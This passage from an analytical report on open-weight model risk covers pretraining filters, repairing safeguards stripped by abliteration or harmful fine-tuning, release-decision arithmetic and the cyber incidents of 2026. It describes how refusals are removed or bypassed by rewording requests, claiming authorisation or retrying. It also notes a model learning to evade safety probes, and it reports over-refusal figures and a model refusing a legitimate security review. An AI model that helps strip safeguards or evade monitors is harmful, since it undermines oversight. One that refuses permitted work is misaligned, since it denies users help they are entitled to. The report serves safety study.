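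For Evo 2, then, D is close to zero, so the best argument for O'Brien and colleagues' filter, that good data will be the bottleneck, hardly applies. Casper and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Wei and colleagues as evidence that filtering out whole scientific fields produces durable safeguards, but filtering out niche topics doesn't. Leaving out one group of viruses while keeping the rest of biology looks more like filtering out a niche topic.

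Someone with a model that handled viral sequences well would still need a laboratory, skill and, usually, DNA ordered from a supplier to make a virus. Suppliers can check those orders even if the model's weights have been modified.

### Hacking and ordinary programming

A developer can leave most text about dangerous biological viruses out of the training data and still have a good general assistant. Hacking knowledge is harder to leave out, because fixing a security flaw takes much the same knowledge as exploiting it, and developers make a good deal of their money from models that program well. Casper and colleagues list how to separate offensive from defensive skill as an open question.

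The TAR results in the table don't show whether the model could still write exploits or do other programming. The hacking questions in WMDP test knowledge, not the ability to write an exploit, and the scores on other subjects come from a general knowledge exam, which is weak evidence of programming ability.

The experience with GLM-5.3 suggests that the separation will be difficult. Zhipu announced the model under the title "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities", which implies that its hacking ability grew out of its programming ability. A company's headline is weak evidence, but if it is right, removing text about hacking from the training data might have made little difference.

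Developers might get around this by training selected abilities into separate parts of a model and withholding those parts at release. Anthropic published work on the idea in July 2026. Concordia AI and Z.AI note that researchers have so far shown it only at small scale. Someone would also still have to decide which abilities count as hacking rather than ordinary programming.

### What developers have used

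Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports of ten widely downloaded families of open models released in 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3, gpt-oss and GLM-4.5. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, though in some cases this was data for later fine-tuning. None mentioned training to resist tampering. Only OpenAI reported testing what its model could do after hostile fine-tuning. Developers may have used methods they didn't report.

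At least one leading open-weight release of 2025, gpt-oss, was pretrained on data filtered to remove dangerous biology content. Developers did not report using the other methods for any of the ten.

The evidence for 2026 is less clear. Zhipu (Z.AI) co-wrote the November framework that calls filtering one of the most durable defences, but it mentions GLM-5.3 only as an example of staged release, in which vetted security partners tested the model before the public got the weights.

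Developers report little filtering, even though O'Brien and colleagues' filter added less than 1% to the computing required. Part of the reason may be that a filter is hard to correct. The developer has to choose what to exclude before pretraining starts and may find out only at the end of the run that too much got through. Casper and colleagues also think companies have little incentive to invest in safeguards that determined users will eventually remove.

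## Whether removed safeguards can be restored

If a company fine-tunes a model for its own work and then finds that the model no longer refuses harmful requests, it can usually restore the refusals, sometimes in minutes. The original developer can't do this for copies on other people's machines. Restoring refusals is therefore much more useful against accidents than against misuse, since someone who removed them on purpose has no reason to put them back.

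If an altered copy contains nothing worth keeping, the simplest repair is to delete it and download the original again. Realignment is for owners who want to keep what their own training added, such as skill at writing database queries. Good realignment restores the model's refusals without damaging that skill.

### Renewed safety fine-tuning

The most direct method is to train the model on more examples of safe behaviour. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues did this in *RealSafe-R1* (2025) with five of the models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. DeepSeek had documented no safety training for these models, so this was closer to adding safeguards for the first time than to restoring them.

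The researchers sent harmful prompts to R1 itself and told it to refuse when it noticed an obvious risk. Even without this instruction, R1 often noticed such risks while reasoning, but then complied. They kept only the responses with a clear refusal, 15,000 in all, and fine-tuned each student on them once. The table gives results before and after this fine-tuning. Harmfulness is a score from 0 to 1 on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests.

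| Student | Harmfulness, plain requests | Harmfulness, with a jailbreak | General ability (average of five tests) | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.62 → 0.00 | 0.48 → 0.02 | 37.6 → 37.4 | 18% → 72% |
| 7 billion | 0.44 → 0.00 | 0.61 → 0.11 | 55.7 → 56.0 | 8% → 89% |
| 8 billion | 0.36 → 0.00 | 0.71 → 0.25 | 54.1 → 55.1 | 7% → 36% |
| 14 billion | 0.30 → 0.00 | 0.72 → 0.15 | 66.4 → 68.7 | 5% → 24% |
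| 32 billion | 0.25 → 0.00 | 0.73 → 0.27 | 69.7 → 70.3 | 5% → 19% |

Yichi Zhang and colleagues call the increase in the last column "slight", which is hard to reconcile with a model that refuses 89% of safe prompts. The safe prompts come from XSTest, whose harmless questions sound dangerous (how to "kill" a computer program, for instance), so these models would refuse far fewer everyday requests. Refusing safe prompts is still a real drawback, and the general ability scores don't reflect it because mathematics problems rarely sound dangerous. All 15,000 training examples end in a refusal, which probably explains why the models refuse so many safe prompts.

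Coding scores fell by 0.6 to 3.6 points at every size, a small loss that the averages don't show, while scores on a test of truthfulness rose. The perfect results on plain requests didn't carry over to harmful prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. The largest student still complied fully with 32% of those, down from 50%.

### Adding back a safety vector

Another method needs no further training of the damaged model. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, call it RESTA. They take a safe model and an unsafe counterpart and subtract one set of weights from the other:

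δ = θ_safe − θ_unsafe

The result, δ, is the safety vector, a list with one number for every weight in the model. They then add a fraction γ of it to the damaged model:

θ_repaired = θ_damaged + γ × δ

Take an imaginary model with only two weights. The safe version has weights (2.0, 1.0) and the unsafe one (1.2, 1.0), so the safety vector is (0.8, 0). A company fine-tunes the safe version on mathematics and ends up with (1.5, 1.6). The second weight has gained something useful, but the first has drifted towards its unsafe value. With γ = 0.5, the repair gives

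(1.5, 1.6) + 0.5 × (0.8, 0) = (1.9, 1.6)

The first weight is almost back to 2.0, and the mathematics is intact. The repair works this well because safety and mathematics depend on different weights in this example. If the safety vector were (0.8, −0.4), the repaired model would be (1.9, 1.4) and would have lost a third of the change from the mathematics training.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the method, with γ = 0.5 throughout, on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot after fine-tuning it on instructions in three languages, on code and on mathematics. On three existing sets of harmful questions, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% for models fine-tuned through a small add-on, and from 9.2% to 1.5% for models with all their weights trained. On the researchers' own set of 550 questions, the rates fell from 33.6% to 12.2% and from 22.2% to 4.3%, respectively.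 The existing sets are the fairer test, because the researchers used 100 of their own questions to make the safety vector.

The RESTA paper reports that the models kept most of their new skills. But *SafeMERGE* (2025) found that RESTA reduced task performance more than other repair methods did, and so did a variant that mixes in the weights of the official chat model. That variant also relies on the official model being safe, which Mistral's isn't. Newer methods try to add back less. *SafeMERGE* merges only some layers, and *LSSF* (2026) first reduces the safety vector to its main components.

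The repair requires a safe model that shares the damaged model's starting weights. For most open-weight models, one is easy to find because the developer published it.

### Repair with a handful of examples

Repairs can take very little data. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chatbots on 100 harmful examples, then repaired each with a single example. That example was a question about getting past security checks, followed by a short refusal. The table shows how often the models answered harmful requests.

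| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

Repairing Llama 2 took a minute or two of computing. When the researchers had also taught the models a useful task, the repair hardly affected it. One Llama model scored 98.3 at writing database queries both before and after. Using more safety examples made the models worse at their tasks without making them much safer. How safe a model became also depended on which example the researchers used. A damaged Llama 2 still answered 16% of harmful requests after being repaired with a refusal about malware, but two of the three general refusals they tried brought the rate to zero.

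After repair, Mistral and Qwen were only slightly safer than before the damage. Mistral still answered one harmful request in six, so a successful repair doesn't mean the model is safe. Jiawen Zhang and colleagues' main tests also don't include harmless requests that sound dangerous, on which the RealSafe-R1 models did badly.

Accidental damage is about as easy to fix. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that fine-tuning on ten safety examples undid the damage from fine-tuning on 100 harmless ones, and that 50 safety examples were enough to undo the damage from 5,000. But the repair restored only the refusals. One Llama model's score on a general knowledge test had fallen from 66% to 31% during fine-tuning on the 5,000 examples, and the repair raised it by only two percentage points.

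Yitong Guo and colleagues also investigated why repair is so easy. They found that a damaged model still produces an internal signal to refuse, but a stronger signal to comply overrides it near the end of the computation. When they copied the final layer's activity from the safe model into the damaged one, at the point where it generates its first word, they restored 97% of the safe model's preference for refusing. Starting the reply with "I'm sorry" also cut harmful answers from 86% to 35% in one damaged Llama model and from 60% to 2% in another, without changing the weights. This fits the theory that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins.

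Many owners compress a model before using it, and they can restore its safeguards in the same step. *Q-realign* (2026) reports doing this for a fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter model within 40 minutes on one gaming graphics card.

Some attempts fail. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the safeguards of Llama 3.1 8B, which raised its share of unsafe answers from 35% to 74%. Training on 500 examples from a popular safety dataset lowered the share only to 63%. A larger dataset covering more kinds of harm worked much better. The first dataset pairs a better answer with a worse one, but the better one isn't always a refusal. This may be why 500 of its examples helped less than one plain refusal did in the other study.

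Rui Zhang and colleagues compared six training methods for restoring removed safeguards. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another instead of imitating a single answer, usually restored the most safety but also tended to reduce general ability the most. Most attempts to remove the safeguards from Google's Gemma 2 had failed, and further safety training with three of the six methods made those still-safe versions less safe. An owner should therefore check that a model needs repair before trying to repair it.

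### Whether restored safeguards last

Few researchers have tried to remove restored safeguards a second time. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports the best test. The researchers started with an abliterated Llama 3 8B and used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect signs of harmful content. They trained the model to shift that activity towards what the probes classed as harmless. They kept updating the probes because the model otherwise learned to evade them while still giving harmful answers.

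The training restored the safeguards. The model lost almost none of its general knowledge or mathematical ability, but it became somewhat worse at following instructions. The researchers then tried to remove the safeguards again, and also tried to remove those of Meta's original chatbot. The table gives the average harmfulness of the answers to 40 requests, on the same scale from 0 to 1.

| Second attempt at removal | Original chatbot | Best restored model |
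|---|---|---|
| Abliteration | 0.09 → 0.76 | 0.13 → 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations | 0.11 → 0.12 | 0.09 → 0.83 |
| Fine-tuning on 400 conversations, a fifth of them harmful | 0.11 → 0.86 | 0.09 → 0.66 |

The restored safeguards held up far better against abliteration, but ordinary fine-tuning destroyed them. Anyone trying to remove the safeguards would choose fine-tuning, so the model is hardly safer than the original against a deliberate attempt. It may be worse for an honest company, since harmless fine-tuning that barely affected the original would destroy the restored safeguards. The researchers suggest that the restored safety is a small change to the weights that later training easily overrides, but they haven't tested this.

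The restored model almost never refuses outright and instead gives odd answers. When asked how to make a bomb, it described a "bomb" as a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers were garbled. These answers are safe enough, but a user who got one in response to a legitimate question would have no idea what had gone wrong.

Rui Zhang and colleagues removed and restored the safeguards of Llama 3.1 8B five times in a row. The safeguards tended to become slightly harder to remove each time, but each repair tended to leave the model less safe than the one before. The model also lost some general ability.

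Adding more safety training doesn't reliably help either. Yitong Guo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B about 10,000 extra safety examples, after which neither model gave any harmful answers in their test. When they then fine-tuned both models on 100 harmless examples, Llama's rate of harmful answers rose to 60%, compared with 75% for the version without the extra safety training, and Qwen's rose to 68%, compared with 64%. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) proposes that models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour, and do so faster the more thoroughly they were aligned, though the Llama result doesn't fit this theory very well.

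All these models have seven to nine billion parameters. Nobody seems to have published a similar test on a restored model close to the size of GLM-5.3, or on one repaired with a safety vector or a single example. The explanation for why those repairs work gives little reason to expect them to last. If a few examples can make a model more likely to refuse again, a few others can probably undo the change.

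### What a hosting company can add

A company that runs an altered model for customers can add safeguards to its service, such as filters and account bans, without changing the weights. It could also realign the model before offering it, as Rui Zhang and colleagues recommend for models from untrusted sources.

A filter has more to do when the model behind it never refuses. Suppose a host receives 1,000 harmful requests, the original model refuses 90% of them, and the filter stops 90% of the rest. Ten get through. If an altered model refuses nothing, the same filter lets through 100. (In practice the difference would probably be smaller, because a request disguised well enough to fool the model is more likely to fool the filter too.)

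These protections cover only the host's own service. Someone whose account the host closes can go to another host or, with enough hardware, run the model privately and retry as often as they like. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Companies that sell access to abliterated models have little reason to add filters, since their customers are paying for models that don't refuse.

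### Correcting a released model

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, excessively flattering. It began to withdraw the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and by 2 May users had an earlier version back. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. None of them had to do anything to get the earlier version, because OpenAI ran the model itself and could change it for everyone.

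OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published that August. If it had discovered a fault and published corrected weights within three days, as quickly as it acted on GPT-4o, people would already have downloaded the faulty version about 300,000 times. This estimate uses the rate of three million downloads a month that Casper and colleagues report. Fewer people would be affected, since one user or automated system may download a model repeatedly, but anyone with a copy can make more.

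Corrected weights would still help. Careful users would switch, and so would many hosting companies, which would protect their customers. But the old version would stay in use wherever people hadn't heard about the correction, and anyone who had fine-tuned it would have to repeat that work on the new one. In principle, the developer could spare them this by publishing the difference between the old and new weights, which they could add to their fine-tuned versions much like a safety vector. But this would help only people who wanted the correction. If the fault were a failure to refuse requests about weapons, the people of most concern would keep the old version on private machines, where takedowns can't remove it.

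OpenAI did much of its checking of gpt-oss before release, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even versions deliberately made harmful did not reach the company's "High" level of capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. Checking beforehand is sensible because nobody can undo the release, but it depends on finding the problems in advance. With GPT-4o, OpenAI recognised how serious the fault was only after the public had the update.

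Developers can't change or retire an open model that others already hold, which also helps the people who build on it. AISI lists this among the advantages of open weights. A hospital or laboratory that has tested one version can keep using it for years, while customers of a closed service have to accept whatever version replaces the one they use.

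## What the evidence implies for releasing weights

Supporters of releasing a model's weights mostly argue that somebody else will soon publish an equivalent anyway, and that defenders need open models. People who favour waiting argue that a release is irreversible and that defenders need a head start on attackers. The strength of each argument depends on how fast copies appear and on what safeguards people would face if they used another model instead.

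### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do without it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made it their standard for judging open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They propose six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack whom and how.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
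3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add, given steps 2 and 3.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, they found too little research to measure the marginal risk of open models. For instance, an experiment in which a model helps someone plan an attack is weak evidence unless the researchers also test how far people get with a web search alone.

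The marginal risk of releasing a model can change even though the model stays the same. In the made-up figures below, each percentage is a criminal's chance of succeeding at some kind of attack, and the marginal risk is how much higher that chance is with the new model than with the best alternative.

| Situation | New open model | Best other open model | Best closed model, with its safeguards | Marginal risk |
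|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 12% | 6% | 9% | 3 points |
| Closed safeguards improve | 12% | 6% | 2% | 6 points |
| Other open models then improve | 12% | 11% | 2% | 1 point |

Better safeguards on closed models therefore increase the marginal risk of an open one, because criminals lose their alternative. Better open models reduce it.

Closed models have not always been much of an obstacle to criminals. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a lone hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request more mildly, said that the work was authorised, and got the help. Uren thinks the same person could now manage with Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs locally. Access to its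 weights would add little for a criminal who was already getting this help from closed models.

Newer closed models seem stricter. Ng (2026) reports in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both refused when his team asked for a security review of its own software. If criminals now meet the same refusals, an open model of a given ability helps them more than it would have a year ago. But these are two anecdotes about different requests, and a patient criminal may still find a wording that works.

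### Substitution

The argument that release adds little because of substitutes goes like this:

1. Another developer will soon publish an open model with the same dangerous ability.
2. After that, people who want to misuse the ability will have it whatever the first developer does.
3. Withholding the first model's weights therefore prevents misuse only until the equivalent comes out.
4. If that period is short, publishing the weights adds little harm.

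The added harm is

added harm = h × m

where h is the extra harm per month from having the ability openly available, and m is the number of months until somebody else would have published an equivalent.

A closed lab deciding whether to publish a model that is better at hacking than any open one can use the open-closed lag to estimate the added damage. Estimates of that lag for hacking mostly fall between four and seven months. If the lag is five months and open access would cause an extra $20 million of damage a month (an invented figure), publishing adds $100 million of damage. The lab can compare that with the benefits of publishing five months early.

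The harm can be large even with a short lag if h, the monthly harm, is large. At $2 billion a month, the same five-month lag would cost $10 billion. The calculation also requires an estimate of the lag for the dangerous ability itself, and nobody has published one for biology.

Now suppose rivals learn from the released weights and published methods, and their equivalent comes out after three months instead of five. The first cost is still $100 million, because m is the time until an equivalent would have appeared *without* the release, which is still five months. Using three months would give $60 million and wrongly treat helping rivals as making the release safer. The rivals will also reach the next level sooner. If a stronger open model that does a further $30 million of damage a month arrives two months early, that adds 30 × 2 = $60 million, for a total of $160 million. Later generations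 could come early too. Such effects are plausible, since other groups reproduced the training method behind DeepSeek-R1 within weeks of its publication.

A more basic difficulty is that every developer can make the same argument. Suppose three developers reach the ability in months 0, 5 and 10, and a fourth, who will publish no matter what, reaches it in month 15. Each of the first three can correctly say that its release adds only five months of public access and $100 million of harm, assuming the next developer publishes. But if all three held back, the public would get the ability 15 months later, avoiding $300 million of harm. Judging releases one at a time hides this total, because each new model looks only slightly more dangerous than the one before it.

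Defenders of the argument can reply that no one can make all the developers hold back. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, points out that this would require the United States and China to cooperate more closely than they have on Taiwan, Iran or climate change. If that's right, a single developer does face a choice about $100 million, not $300 million, but it still needs a reason to believe that the next developer will publish.

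For a company that already publishes its models, m may be much shorter than the open-closed lag, because its nearest open rivals are closer behind. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 two to three months before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is probably at least as good at hacking. If Moonshot would have released its model at the same time even without GLM-5.3, Zhipu's release gave the public this level of hacking ability only two to three months sooner.

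### Irreversibility

The formula above works only if the developer knows roughly how dangerous its model is. Often it doesn't, which is the basis of an argument for waiting:

1. Nobody can recall published weights.
2. Some of a model's dangers come to light only later.
3. A developer that waits can still publish, but one that has published can't go back.
4. Waiting therefore has a value of its own, even when publishing looks worthwhile on present evidence.

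There are good reasons to believe the second premise. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner raises the possibility that someone will find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Evaluators have seen milder versions of this. For example, a larger token budget more than tripled the length of the hacking tasks GPT-5.3-Codex could handle.

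Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value", and a two-period example shows how it works. Suppose an open model brings $10 million of benefit in each period. There is a 10% chance that a serious danger comes to light at the end of the first period, and if the weights are public by then, the danger causes $150 million of harm in the second. The expected results, in millions of dollars, are:

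- publish now: 10 + 10 − 0.1 × 150 = 5
- never publish: 0
- wait, then publish only if no danger has appeared: 0.9 × 10 = 9

Publishing now is better than never publishing, so a simple comparison of costs and benefits would favour it. But waiting is better still. If b is the benefit per period, p the chance of bad news and D the harm, waiting wins whenever

pD > (1 + p)b

With these figures, publishing now is the worse choice if the harm is above $110 million. If the harm were $100 million, publishing now would be slightly better, by 10 to 9.

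Waiting helps only if the developer learns something in the meantime, and it may learn little about what the public would do with a model that sits unused. One solution is to offer the model as a closed service first. If the service delivers half the benefit in the first period, and the developer publishes the weights in the second unless it has seen a danger, the expected result is 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, the highest of the options considered so far.

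The conclusion reverses if a rival will publish an equivalent model at the start of the second period, regardless of what anyone has discovered by then. The expected harm is then 15 whether or not the developer waits. Publishing now is worth 20 − 15 = 5, and waiting is worth 10 − 15 = −5, since the public would have only the rival's model, for one period. So waiting is most useful to a developer that is well ahead, or whose rivals would also hold back if they learned of the danger.

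The kind of danger also matters. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* contrasts criminal hacking with a takeover by superintelligent AI. Hacking would cause billions of dollars of damage, but people would see it happening and could respond. A superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until it was ready, so people would have to prepare before any harm was visible. On that view, the fact that a release can't be undone is a weak reason to withhold a model whose main danger is hacking.

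That conclusion seems hasty, because criminals would keep the weights they had even if governments restricted the next release. The better argument for release is that an unchanged hacking model becomes less dangerous as software improves. A model that can exploit this year's browsers may be of little use against those of 2029, provided people fix their software. There is less reason to expect the same of biological weapons, because people can't develop and distribute a vaccine as quickly as a browser update.

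### Head start

If defenders can use a period of delay to make systems safer, even a short one may be worth having:

1. The best closed models give warning of what open models will be able to do some months later.
2. Defenders with that warning, or with access to the closed models, can fix weaknesses in the meantime.
3. Attackers can't use a weakness that defenders have already fixed.
4. Delaying open release therefore reduces harm, even though the ability spreads in the end.

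Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer" and presents it as an alternative to trying to stop dangerous abilities from spreading at all. Toner thinks that approach would fail because the cost of matching any fixed level of ability keeps falling. If nuclear weapons needed less uranium each year, Toner argues, anyone with a large enough plot of land would eventually be under scrutiny, because ordinary soil contains traces of it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, even though enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

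Defenders could use the buffer to train power grid operators, screen DNA orders or stockpile protective equipment, none of which requires AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also recommends this kind of preparation, because limiting the spread of AI gets harder as developers multiply and prevents good uses along with bad ones. Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer: keeping new frontier models private for a while and getting better at forecasting their abilities.

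The largest attempt to use such a buffer, Project Glasswing, began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. The first group therefore got access about 143 days before GLM-5.3's public release, and the second about 87 days before.

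Some partners used the time well. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to both better models and Mozilla's improved techniques for directing them and filtering out false alarms.

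Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, did much worse. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of them itself. By 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 severe flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed 75. A severe flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic expected many more fixes to follow, because most of the reports were recent.

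Fixes came slowly. By 2 November, Mythos Preview and Anthropic's other scans had produced 37,966 findings of all severities. VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, counts only 217 of them as fixed in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). That count is too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared it with Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 629 findings for which maintainers have published a fix. Those 629 are 12% of the 5,087 findings Anthropic had reported to maintainers, and under 2% of the total. Outsiders can't count the fixes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own software.

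A low number of fixes is less alarming if many of the findings are trivial or wrong. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings they checked, but Anthropic's definition of a valid finding includes duplicates and problems that maintainers decide not to fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, judged that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner did not describe vulnerabilities. The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks there is "something fishy" about Anthropic's data and criticises the company for withholding details (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

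VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws whose discovery it could credit to Anthropic, which it takes as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The low number could equally mean that the head start worked, since its purpose is to find flaws before attackers do.

A fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a fix in its code and work out what was wrong before the update reaches users. The time between the fix appearing in the code and the update reaching users is called the patch gap. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had turned eight of 18 recent Firefox fixes into working exploits without help. It had also built eight full attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public.

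Four months later, an open model could do something similar. In an experiment by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 acted as an unsophisticated attacker with a limited budget (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The model could use only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out, and it had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from anyone who visited it. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

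Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but Epoch spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including a realistic test environment. A criminal starting from nothing would also have to do some of that preparation. Epoch then spent a similar amount trying to attack Google Chrome in the same way, and failed. No provider's safeguards stopped the researchers, who told the model that the work was a security exercise.

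Firefox and Chrome now update weekly. Suppose a fix becomes public just after one update and reaches users in the next. An attacker who needs 12 hours to build an exploit can use it for six and a half days, and one who needs 48 hours can use it for five. If the same work takes a human expert two weeks, users get the fix before the exploit exists. So once a model like GLM-5.3 is public, publishing a fix can expose users for most of a week, when previously the fix would have reached nearly everyone in time. People who install updates late are exposed for longer.

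This is a serious objection to relying on a head start, but the head start still has some use. Someone who downloaded GLM-5.3 in September could use a flaw that Mozilla fixed in April only against people running an old browser. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a second, previously unknown flaw to get past the browser's other protections. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October after Epoch reported it, which should make later attacks harder. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship and then ship them faster. They don't say whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

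### Defence and openness

People who want weights published think that defenders gain more:

1. Defenders can use a capable model to find and fix flaws in their own systems.
2. They outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can test software before releasing it.
3. Many of them can't get the best closed models, or can't rely on them in an emergency.
4. Publishing weights therefore strengthens defence more than attack.

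Saxe presents much of this argument and adds that defenders have more to gain from new tools than attackers do, because skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation. Saxe also notes that AI has been good at social engineering (tricking people into giving access) for several years without transforming crime.

Two incidents support the third premise. Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July break-in after closed models failed to help. Ng's team began reviewing OpenWorker, its open-source AI agent, with GPT-5.6 Sol, which mapped out possible ways to attack the software and then refused to go further. The team finished the review with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Ng can't think of any security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code.

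But OpenWorker's code is public, so an attacker could submit exactly the same request. A developer of a closed model can deal with this by checking identities. Anthropic has a programme that lets verified security professionals work without some of the usual safeguards. This gives defenders much of what they want without giving it to everyone, but a small team may not qualify, and a company under attack can't wait for approval. Baptista and Chen reported that when Zhipu launched GLM-5.3, it argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the current restrictions excessive and likely to harm security in the long run.

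Saxe has also written the best reply to the optimistic view, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. It describes criminals managing teams of AI agents that break into a network, stay there and spread, with only occasional human attention. If the agents ran on private hardware, no company would be monitoring them. Open models are also cheap for both attackers and defenders. One long attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

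Saxe's two posts are compatible. In the first, Saxe recommends giving defenders strong, monitored closed models, which attackers will tend to avoid, but also supports open releases, partly because American labs have largely left the open market to Chinese ones. Saxe worries more about Chinese-controlled models running commands on Western servers than about what criminals would gain from a strong American open model.

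Researchers and smaller countries also benefit. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. Gomes cites a survey that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, of which 30 had the chips that AI needs. The United States and China had nearly as many of these regions (49) as all other countries combined (52). Countries without such chips can download a small model, adapt it to local needs and run it on ordinary servers. If restrictions cut off this access, Gomes expects people to turn to informal channels and foreign providers, where there is less oversight.

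But benefits, like risks, have to be judged by what a release adds to the models already available. Hugging Face and Ng's team managed with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which were already public, so their experience supports having capable open models more than it supports publishing GLM-5.3. A country that can run only small models gains little from the weights of a 753-billion-parameter model, at least until someone distils it. The best argument for publishing a more dangerous model is that defenders need it for work existing open models can't do. Zhipu says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them severe, according to Axios. That suggests the newer models may be useful for such work, though the figure doesn't separate GLM-5.3 from its predecessors.

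### What followed GLM-5.3's release

Criminals were interested in open models before GLM-5.3. In June, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). In August, just before Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, researchers at the company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

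Predictions about a stronger open model had been alarming. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained Mythos. Nathan Lambert was less worried, although Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* conceded that the danger to computer systems was far more tangible than earlier worries about open models.

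In early October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert wrote that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". Lambert also argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April. In Lambert's view, a leak would have led to more attacks, but it would have sped up existing trends rather than suddenly increased the risk.

Some people used the name "Black October" for the wave of severe vulnerabilities that followed in widely used software, including GitLab, which programmers use to store and manage code, and PHP, the language behind many websites. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier view but admitted to being "nervous about it". Lambert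 now thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and forced change in how companies maintain software, and gave more credit to people who had warned of a period of instability without predicting catastrophe.

The October wave is weak evidence for either side. A published vulnerability often means that a defender found the flaw first, and it doesn't show that anyone was attacked. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) treats the PHP flaws mainly as a reason for steady investment in open-source security. An exploit is also only one part of a crime. To use Epoch's Firefox attack, for example, a criminal would still have to get people to visit the web page and then profit from the stolen files. The Binance theft was a real crime, but cryptocurrency companies have a long history of thefts, so Lambert doesn't consider them a good indicator.

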